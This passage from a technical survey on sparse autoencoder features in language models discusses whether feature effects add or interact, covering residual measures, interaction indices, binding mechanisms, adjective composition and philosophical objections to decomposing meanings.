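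The reported SAR₂ values are too high, because fitting 137 coefficients to 256 subsets adds error. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the values as precise, and show that the residual fell as they fitted to more subsets. A standard approximation for least squares predicts this fall. With *p* coefficients and *n* fitting points, the error on new data is about 1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) times the true residual.

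| Subsets used for fitting | Reported residual | Predicted factor | Residual divided by factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.2 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.5 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.6 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.2 | 0.0042 |

The last column hardly changes, so fitting error accounts for nearly all of the fall. The true pairwise residual is probably less than half the reported one, and pairs explain more of the interaction than the paper's figures suggest. SAR₁ has only 17 coefficients, so it should be just 7% too high.

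SAR also depends on which latents the experimenter selects. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of latents from 6 to 20 raised SAR₁ for number comparison from 0.046 to 0.087. SAR therefore describes a chosen set of latents on a given prompt with a given readout, not the model as a whole.

An SAE's reconstruction accuracy also does not show whether its feature effects add. Across six SAEs for the same layer, SAR₁ had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction of change, while reconstruction error had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01. Some of this difference is built in, since SAR₁ and the direction errors both come from the same additive model. Still, better reconstruction clearly did not make effects more additive.

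### What the readouts imply

For five of the six behaviours, the readout is the difference between two logits. Softmax creates no interaction in this difference, so the residuals come from the layers after the intervention, including the final normalisation, and exclude any intersection that softmax produces. In the five-word example, "Texas" and "capital" add exactly on the logit scale, so SAR₁ would be 0 even though the model strongly favours "Austin". A low residual is therefore evidence against a large role for conjunction features in later layers, but the model's answers can still show intersections.

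Factual recall, the behaviour closest to the Austin case, is the exception because its readout is the logit of the correct word alone. If removing latents shifts every logit by the same amount, this readout changes but the probabilities do not. Factual recall had the highest median residual in Gemma (0.053) and Mistral (0.055) and the second highest in Llama (0.077). Some of that residual could come from interactions between latents that shift all logits equally. Repeating the measurement with the difference between the logits of the correct word and a plausible alternative, such as "Austin" and "Houston", would remove any such shift and show how much of the residual remains.

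Other readouts can introduce interactions of their own. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error based on log-probabilities, and splits each latent's contribution into two perpendicular parts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the two parts separately had a total effect of 2.23 over 50 latents. Removing each contribution whole had a total effect of 1.99, so even two parts of one latent need not have additive effects on this scale.

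### Sixteen steering directions

Ma and colleagues also applied their method to steering. They took 16 published SAE directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer between 12 and 30. Each direction's activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. They tested 1,024 subsets of these directions at fixed strengths and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. They used half of the subsets for fitting and half for evaluation.

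| | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Ordering error | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The additive residual is nearly eight times the highest median in the 18 main settings, but this doesn't necessarily mean that steering directions interact more than the latents already active in a prompt. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest logit. Suppose the correct option trails by 1.5 and two directions each raise its logit by 1. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but the two together do, so accuracy follows an AND even though the logits add exactly. If the correct option trails by 0.5, either direction alone is enough, so accuracy follows an OR. Averaging over many questions smooths out these jumps, but not completely if steering changes only a few answers.

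The intervention also differed from the main experiments, which changed a single layer. Here, a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which directions are added at later layers. Measuring the difference between the logit of the correct option and the highest logit among the wrong ones, on the same questions, would show how much of the 0.64 comes from using accuracy as the readout.

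Results for individual subjects were erratic. With 100 questions each, the additive residual ranged from 0.22 for engineering to 0.92 for chemistry, and the pairwise model had a higher residual than the additive one in five of the 14 subjects. The pairwise model can do worse even when pairs interact, because its extra coefficients add fitting error. Without that error, the overall pairwise residual would be about 0.28 instead of 0.39, by the approximation above. The additive figure is also imprecise, since a smaller run with 16 directions gave 0.78.

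### Depth

Effects were usually more additive in later layers. Ma and colleagues compared an early and a late layer for name copying, factual recall and naming the recipient in the three main models. SAR₁ was lower in the late layer in eight of the nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, it fell from 0.298 to 0.013.

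Effects may be more additive at later layers because the latents there are better building blocks, or because an intervention there passes through fewer nonlinear layers. To separate the two explanations, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with rotated contributions, which also became more additive at later layers in eight of the nine cases. Much of the trend may therefore have nothing to do with the latents. However, the latents had lower residuals than the rotations in all 33 comparisons, which covered every layer tested, so their advantage does not depend on depth.

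The number of remaining layers can't fully explain how SAR₁ changes across layers either. For name copying in Llama, SAR₁ fell from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.04 at layer 21, then rose to 0.26 at layer 27. It also rose near the end for number comparison in Llama and Gemma. The 16 most active latents differ from layer to layer, so those in late layers may have larger or more redundant effects.

### Indices that keep the sign

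Game theorists have studied the same problem with players in place of features and a group's earnings in place of the readout. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews several interaction indices, which assign a number to each pair or larger group of players. For a pair, the main indices compute the four-case interaction with each set of other players already present, then take a weighted average over those sets, and they differ only in the weights. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every set equally, so a pair's contribution to the variance in Ma and colleagues' theorem is the square of a quarter of this index.

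The Banzhaf index keeps the sign that SAR discards. Ma and colleagues' pairwise models already contain this information, because the fitted weight on each pair estimates its index. Reporting how many weights are positive and how many are negative would show whether AND-like or OR-like combinations are more common. Interpreting the sign also requires the features' separate effects, because two features that lower the readout only when both are present have an interaction of −1, the same as an OR that raises it.

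An average index can still be 0 when two features interact. They might reinforce each other when a third feature is present and counteract each other when it is absent. SAR₁ would detect this as a three-way interaction.

The indices also differ on larger conjunctions. If a readout is 1 only when three features are all present, the Banzhaf index gives each of the three pairs 1/2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index whose scores add up to the total effect, and it gives each pair 1/3. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that all three features are necessary. Tsai and colleagues point out that the usual axioms single out one way of assigning credit to individual features but not to interactions, so every interaction index involves a further choice.

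Researchers mostly apply these indices to words in the input rather than latents inside the model. In sentiment analysis, for example, Dhamdhere and colleagues expect "not" and "good" to interact. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with text length. *SPEX* (2025) handles texts of about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and it reproduced a model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score words separately. On a question-answering dataset, the interactions it found also agreed with human annotations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations only list relevant words, so they can't confirm how the words combine.

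### Extracting AND and OR

Related work tries to explain a network's output as a sum of AND and OR interactions between input words. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give an example of each. The words in "raining cats and dogs" form an AND, because masking any of them destroys the meaning of heavy rain. "Boring" and "disappointing" in a film review form an OR, because either is enough to make the review negative. For a pair of words, the AND score is the four-case interaction with all other words masked. The OR score is the negative of that interaction when measured with all other words present.

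Before calculating these scores, the researchers have to divide the output into a part to explain with ANDs and a part to explain with ORs. The output does not determine this division, since for binary features

*a* OR *b* = *a* + *b* − (*a* AND *b*)

so every OR is also two separate effects and a negative AND. A natural solution is to choose the division that needs the fewest interactions. But when the researchers did this twice for the same sentence and the same BERT model, from different starting values, the two sets of 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. They therefore look for interactions that several networks trained on the same task have in common. Agreement between networks makes an interaction less likely to be an accident of the search, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the formula.

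Interventions can separate the two patterns without dividing up the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that removing one input to an AND changes the result when both are present, whereas restoring one when both are missing does not. For an OR, only restoring an input has an effect; if the effects add, both removing and restoring do.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort the connections between attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small. On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, ANDs typically joined components with different functions, while ORs joined components that could stand in for one another. Additive connections contributed most to the output. One search method found about equal numbers of the three types, while another found far more additive connections.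 This way of sorting also misclassifies some additive connections as AND or OR if one of the two searches it uses returns more connections than the other.

The same comparison for Ma and colleagues' 16 latents would take 34 runs per prompt, compared with the 384 they already use. These are two baselines, 16 runs that each remove one latent from the full set, and 16 that each restore one to the empty set. If removing a latent matters but restoring it does not, the latent probably takes part in an AND. If the reverse holds, it probably has a substitute among the other 15.

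## Combinations that are neither sums nor intersections

An additive model of features can predict a readout accurately and still leave out which property belongs to which object. Olah's compositional code, for example, represented a picture of a red circle and a blue square the same way as a picture of a blue circle and a red square. Adding a vector for each property also gives the same result for both pictures. Neither a union nor an intersection captures the difference between them, which is the binding of properties to objects.

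### Three ways to bind

Wattenberg and Viégas sort the proposed remedies into three classes: binding by matrices, by tensors and by references between tokens.

In matrix binding, a network multiplies each vector by a matrix that stands for its role and then adds the results. If **x** is the circle's colour and **y** is the square's colour, the state is *A***x** + *B***y**. For example, let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1). The matrix *A* copies a colour into the first two of four coordinates, and *B* copies it into the last two.

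In tensor binding, the network multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector. The result is a grid of numbers called an outer product. The network makes one grid for each object and adds the grids together. If circle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), the grid has a row for each colour and a column for each shape.

| Method | Red circle, blue square | Blue circle, red square |
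|---|---|---|
| Sum of the colours | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Matrix binding | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Tensor binding, row for red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tensor binding, row for blue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both methods distinguish the pictures, and in this example they store the same four numbers. But matrix binding needs a ready-made matrix for each role, while an outer product can use any vector as a role. To find the circle's colour, a later step multiplies the grid by the vector for "circle", which gives (1, 0), or red. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the general formula, and recovery is exact if the role vectors are perpendicular. If "circle" and "square" had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the result would be red plus 0.2 times blue.

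The outer product of two vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 17 million entries, so most schemes compress it back to the original size and accept some error. Matrix binding can keep the original size by using random rotations for *A* and *B*, but each feature then has a separate direction for each role, which increases interference.

These duplicates would complicate the search for features. With 1,000 features and two roles, an SAE might find 2,000 directions under matrix binding, and up to a million under tensor binding. "Red" as the circle's colour and "red" as the square's colour would look like unrelated latents. The direction that best predicts a behaviour might also be the wrong one to use for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a rotated copy of the previous token's features to the current token. A probe for toxic text could learn only the rotated copy, even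 though the next word depends more on the unrotated original. They call their arguments conjectural and report mixed evidence for tensor-like binding in real networks, with largely negative results for CLIP, a model of images and text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

References between tokens avoid the mixed sum. A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it can keep "red" and "circle" apart and record that they belong together. The record can be a pointer, which gives the other token's position, or an ID, a label that both tokens share. An ID may be arbitrary and change from text to text, so an SAE, which learns directions that recur, might never find it.

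### How language models bind

Most of the recent evidence suggests that language models use references. Attention is well suited to this because it compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens. *Attention as Binding* (2025) offers an interpretation of attention, rather than a measurement, in which keys are roles and values are the contents that fill them. Under this interpretation, attention comes closest to true binding when the keys are nearly perpendicular and the attention falls on few tokens.

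The labels seem to depend largely on order. Suppose a text puts an apple in box A, a banana in box B and cherries in box C. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that a model represents box B as the second box and retrieves the second fruit, whatever the boxes and fruits are. Researchers can test for such a label by swapping it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), they average the model's state at the queried name, separately for names from the first pair in a text and names from the second. Then, for names not used in the averages, they subtract one average from the state and add the other. If the model now gives the other name's attribute, it is using the label to match names with attributes.

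*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts in which each entity has several attributes. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" therefore has entity index 2 and relation index 2. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear method could read both indices from the state at the attribute's token, most clearly in the middle layers. These states formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along another.

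Dai and colleagues checked that the models use this grid by asking the models for Jose's city by analogy with Sean and Perm, and shifting the relation index of "Perm". The logit of the original answer fell, and the logit of the attribute matching the new index rose. Disturbing the attributes' states along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

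Retrieval from the grid is an intersection, since the answer is the one attribute that belongs to both entity 2 and relation 2. But the indices behave like positions on a scale. The point halfway between entity 1 and entity 3 is roughly entity 2, so averaging their indices would select entity 2 rather than either of the originals, much as Monday plus Wednesday points towards Tuesday.

Order alone does not explain how models retrieve items from long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. They replaced the model's state at the last token with the state from another text, which listed Ann second, said she loved pie and asked about her. The model's new answer shows what the copied state referred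 to.

| If the copied state refers to | The answer becomes |
|---|---|
| The second person in the list | jam |
| Whatever Ann loves | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

With 20 entries in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for the first and last entries. In the middle, position alone accounted for about 20% of the answers, and the model often chose a neighbouring entry. References by partner ("whatever Ann loves") and direct references to a word mattered more there. Direct references are necessary because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it can't store "tea" at "Tim" to prepare for a question about who loves tea.

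Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted the model's output with a formula that adds a score for each kind of reference and then applies a softmax. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95, a rule that used only position scored 0.44, and equal probabilities for all entries scored 0.50. In ordinary use, all three references point to the same word, so their scores add up and the softmax gives that word a high probability, as it did with "Austin". The references also strengthen or weaken one another when they point to nearby entries, but the formula predicts the output well without including this interaction. However, the researchers fitted and tested it on averages of 150 runs, so it may predict single answers less well.

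Models also must update a binding when a text moves an object or changes its state. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced this updating to a small set of attention heads. In Gemma models, the binding information appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in Llama models it is mainly in the keys.

### Red cars, small elephants and fake guns

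Even when a text describes only one object, its properties may not combine by intersection. Linguists classify adjectives by the conclusions they allow.

| Phrase | Does the noun still apply? | Does the adjective still apply under a broader noun? |
|---|---|---|
| red car | Yes, it is a car | Yes, it is a red vehicle |
| small elephant | Yes, it is an elephant | No, it is not a small animal |
| fake gun | No, it is not a gun | It is not a weapon of any kind |

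Red cars are the things that are both red and cars. Small elephants are elephants that are small relative to other elephants. They are not the intersection of elephants with a fixed set of small things, because every small elephant would then also be a small animal. "Fake" excludes things the noun describes, so a fake elephant is not an elephant.

Addition can still produce "small elephant" if size is a graded feature. Suppose a model stores the logarithm of height, and a typical elephant is 3 metres tall and a typical mouse 3 centimetres. If "small" always subtracts log 1.5, a small elephant is 2 metres tall and a small mouse 2 centimetres. The vectors add exactly, but the result is not the intersection of elephants with small things. An on/off feature for "small" would not capture this difference.

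"Fake" is harder because it removes different properties from different nouns. A fake gun looks like a gun but can't fire, and a fake flower looks like a flower but doesn't grow. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (Kartsaklis, 2014) describes models that treat adjectives and verbs as functions, with an adjective represented as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector. Suppose four coordinates stand for "gun-shaped", "can fire", "flower-shaped" and "grows". A gun is then (1, 1, 0, 0) and a flower is (0, 0, 1, 1). A matrix that keeps the first and third coordinates and sets the others to zero turns the gun into (1, 0, 0, 0), a fake gun, and the flower into (0, 0, 1, 0), a fake flower.

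In *No Word is an Island*, Dima, de Kok and colleagues (2019) compared ways to build a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. Plain addition gives "car factory" and "factory car" the same vector. A single transformation for all phrases can give them different vectors, but it combines the words in "black car" and "fast car" in the same way, although colours and physical qualities probably modify a noun differently. Giving each of 18,481 words its own matrix took about 740 million parameters and didn't cover words missing from the training phrases. Dima and colleagues instead applied 100 shared transformations to each pair of words and combined the results, so that similar words would compose in similar ways. This method did better than the earlier ones on compounds and adjective phrases in English, German and Dutch.

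A transformer could do something comparable without a matrix for each word. Attention can copy "fake" to the position of "gun", where an MLP layer can respond to the pair. The four-case test would detect the cancellation only with the right readout. If the readout is whether the model treats the object as able to fire, the results should be 0 with neither concept, 0 with "fake", 1 with "gun" and 0 with both, so the interaction is −1. If the readout is whether the object looks like a gun, the results are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the interaction is 0. A good experiment would therefore steer the same "fake" feature on several nouns and check whether the model stops treating guns as able to fire and flowers as able to grow.

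### The pet fish problem

Every pet fish is both a pet and a fish, so "pet fish" looks like an intersection, but a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, while a typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is more like a salmon. This is a problem for the theory that people represent a concept by a typical example and judge other things by their similarity to it. One simple rule rates how well something fits a combined concept by taking the lower of its ratings for the two parts. That rule wrongly implies that a goldfish can't be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet.

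Adding logits avoids this limit. Suppose "pet" adds 4 to the logits of "dog" and "cat" and 3 to that of "goldfish", while "fish" adds 4 to the logits of "salmon" and "cod" and 3 to that of "goldfish".

| Word | "pet" | "fish" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| cat | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| goldfish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| salmon | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| cod | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

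"Goldfish" ranks third with either concept alone and first with both. A word's softmax probability depends on the other words' scores as well as its own, so a word that fits both concepts fairly well can get a higher probability than words that fit one of them perfectly.

Addition does not explain properties that neither concept suggests. Pet fish usually live in tanks, while most pets live in houses and most fish in the sea. If neither "pet" nor "fish" raises the logit of "tank" relative to the logits of "house" and "sea", adding their effects won't either. A model could produce "tank" in two steps, as in the Dallas prompt, if "pet" and "fish" activated features for goldfish, which then promoted "tank". At least one of these steps would have to be nonlinear, because a chain of linear steps only adds the separate effects. A positive interaction in the logit difference between "tank" and "sea"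 would therefore be evidence that some layer had responded to the combination.

### Predicting errors from angles

Another approach is to look for the combinations that a particular model gets wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these errors from the directions of the separate concepts, without running the combined prompt. Garg and colleagues had shown that suitable probes can recover features whose directions overlap. Lu and colleagues argue that a real model's later layers recover features less accurately than such probes, so overlapping concepts interfere when a task requires both.

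They define compositional interference as

CI = the largest value, over all *i*, of (1/*n*) Σ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ)|, summed over *j* ≠ *i*

where **a**₁ to **a**ₙ are the vectors for the concepts involved. For two vectors, this is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity. A higher value should mean a higher risk of failure.

The first task was SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on it, varying their size and the share of possible commands they saw during training. The second task used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. One vector came from asking who wrote *1984* and the other from asking when George Orwell was born. The third task was recalling facts in ten languages other than English. One vector came from the English version of the question, and the rest were the main directions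 of variation in text in the target language. The second and third tasks used existing language models, and the researchers focused on cases where the model could handle the separate parts, so that errors came from combining them.

They ranked the examples by interference and scored the ranking with PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the examples ranked as riskiest. A random ranking scores the same as the overall failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

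| Task and model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was largest in Dutch and smallest in Korean. In two other models, ranking by interference beat a random ranking for 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5, a model that may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a language.

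Interference is a reliable but weak signal of whether the model will answer correctly. For two-step questions in Llama 3.2 3B, its correlation with correctness was −0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by interference and compared average accuracy, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 in absolute value, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. The measure is therefore useful for choosing a set of hard questions, but not for predicting whether the model will fail on a particular one.

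For two-step questions, the vectors formed clusters by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. The result also depends on this step, because without it the correlation changed sign to +0.18 and the ranking did slightly worse than a random one. They attribute this to some clusters having both higher interference and higher accuracy, which hid the opposite trend within each cluster. This explanation is plausible, and the trend does appear within clusters, but in the main experiment they identified the clusters by inspecting plots. For OLMo and Qwen they used an automatic method, and the ranking still beat a random one, so the result does not depend only on their choice of clusters.

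Because the researchers knew all of SCAN's training data, they could check other explanations. Interference correlated more strongly with accuracy than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. The researchers also trained models on identical data with different random seeds and kept the 75 that were not close to perfect. For each model, they ordered its own ranking and those from the other 74 from worst (1) to best (75). A model's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with the 38th expected by chance. Each model's geometry therefore contains a little information specific to its own errors.

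None of these tests changed the angle between two concepts and observed the effect on the answer, so overlap may accompany failure without causing it. The theory also doesn't predict a large effect for pairs. In the linear version of the argument, the error bound for two equally strong features with cosine similarity *r* has a term proportional to √(1 + |*r*|), which is only 22% larger at 0.5 than at 0. Overlap can also help, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason accuracy did not follow the trend among the highest-ranked tenth of questions in OLMo and Qwen. A more direct test would be to remove the overlapping part from one of the two vectors during a combined question and check whether the model's accuracy improves.

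### Whether meanings have parts

All of this assumes that breaking a model's state into features is informative. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) denies that doing so breaks meanings into parts. He defends holism, the view that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. Language models fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. For Grindrod, a word's neighbours matter rather than its position, so two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meaning.

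SAEs suggest a rival view, on which the meaning of "king" is a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each to some degree. Grindrod argues by analogy that this view does not follow from the fact that adding up the latents reproduces the model's state. If we print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we can rebuild the words from the strips, but the strips are not parts of the words' meanings.

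Grindrod also doubts that actual latents look like basic meanings. In the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, four latents are noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the body. The first accounts for most of the activity, and it is hardly simpler than the word itself. Later SAEs have up to 34 million latents, far more than there are words to analyse. Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words in the network of meanings, not beneath them.

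This requires features to be separate, countable items, but another direction always lies between any two. Grindrod answers that most intermediate directions mean nothing, such as those between a latent for Helen Keller and one for Jane Goodall. Days of the week are a counterexample, since the direction between Monday and Wednesday represents Tuesday. He allows that some meanings are continuous, so the example limits his claim more than it refutes it.

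Grindrod also discusses an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to the idea that meanings have parts. Everything red is coloured, so "coloured" looks like a part of the meaning of "red". If it is, removing it should leave whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But it is hard to see how anything could have that property without being coloured. If nothing can, the remainder is enough to pick out red things, and the meaning of "red" doesn't need "coloured" as a part.

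In terms of extensions, the problem is to find a set whose intersection with the coloured things is exactly the red things. The set of red things is one solution, but it makes "coloured" redundant. Every other solution adds some colourless things to the red things, and "red or colourless" is hardly a natural part of the meaning of "red". Grindrod adds that graded features make the problem harder, because it is unclear what half of "royal" would mean. He endorses no particular reply.

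Someone who uses features to explain how a model works can reply that features need not be definitions. Subtracting a "coloured" direction from a "red" one always leaves a vector, and researchers can put it into the model and observe the effect whether or not it means anything. They can also add "royal" at half strength and measure what changes. In the five-word example, steering with "Texas" and "capital" at half strength gave "Austin" a probability of 0.50, and this did not require a definition of half a capital. Grindrod himself accepts that successful steering, though artificial, suggests that features play a causal role.

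Dai and colleagues' indices support this reply. "Entity 2" is not part of the meaning of "Berlin", yet shifting such an index changes which city the model names. But accepting the reply means that researchers can't rely on a feature's label to predict its effects. They have to test those effects by experiment, within the range of states that the model normally reaches. They also have to test combinations separately, because knowing how "fake" changes the meaning of "gun" isn't enough to know how it changes the meaning of "flower".
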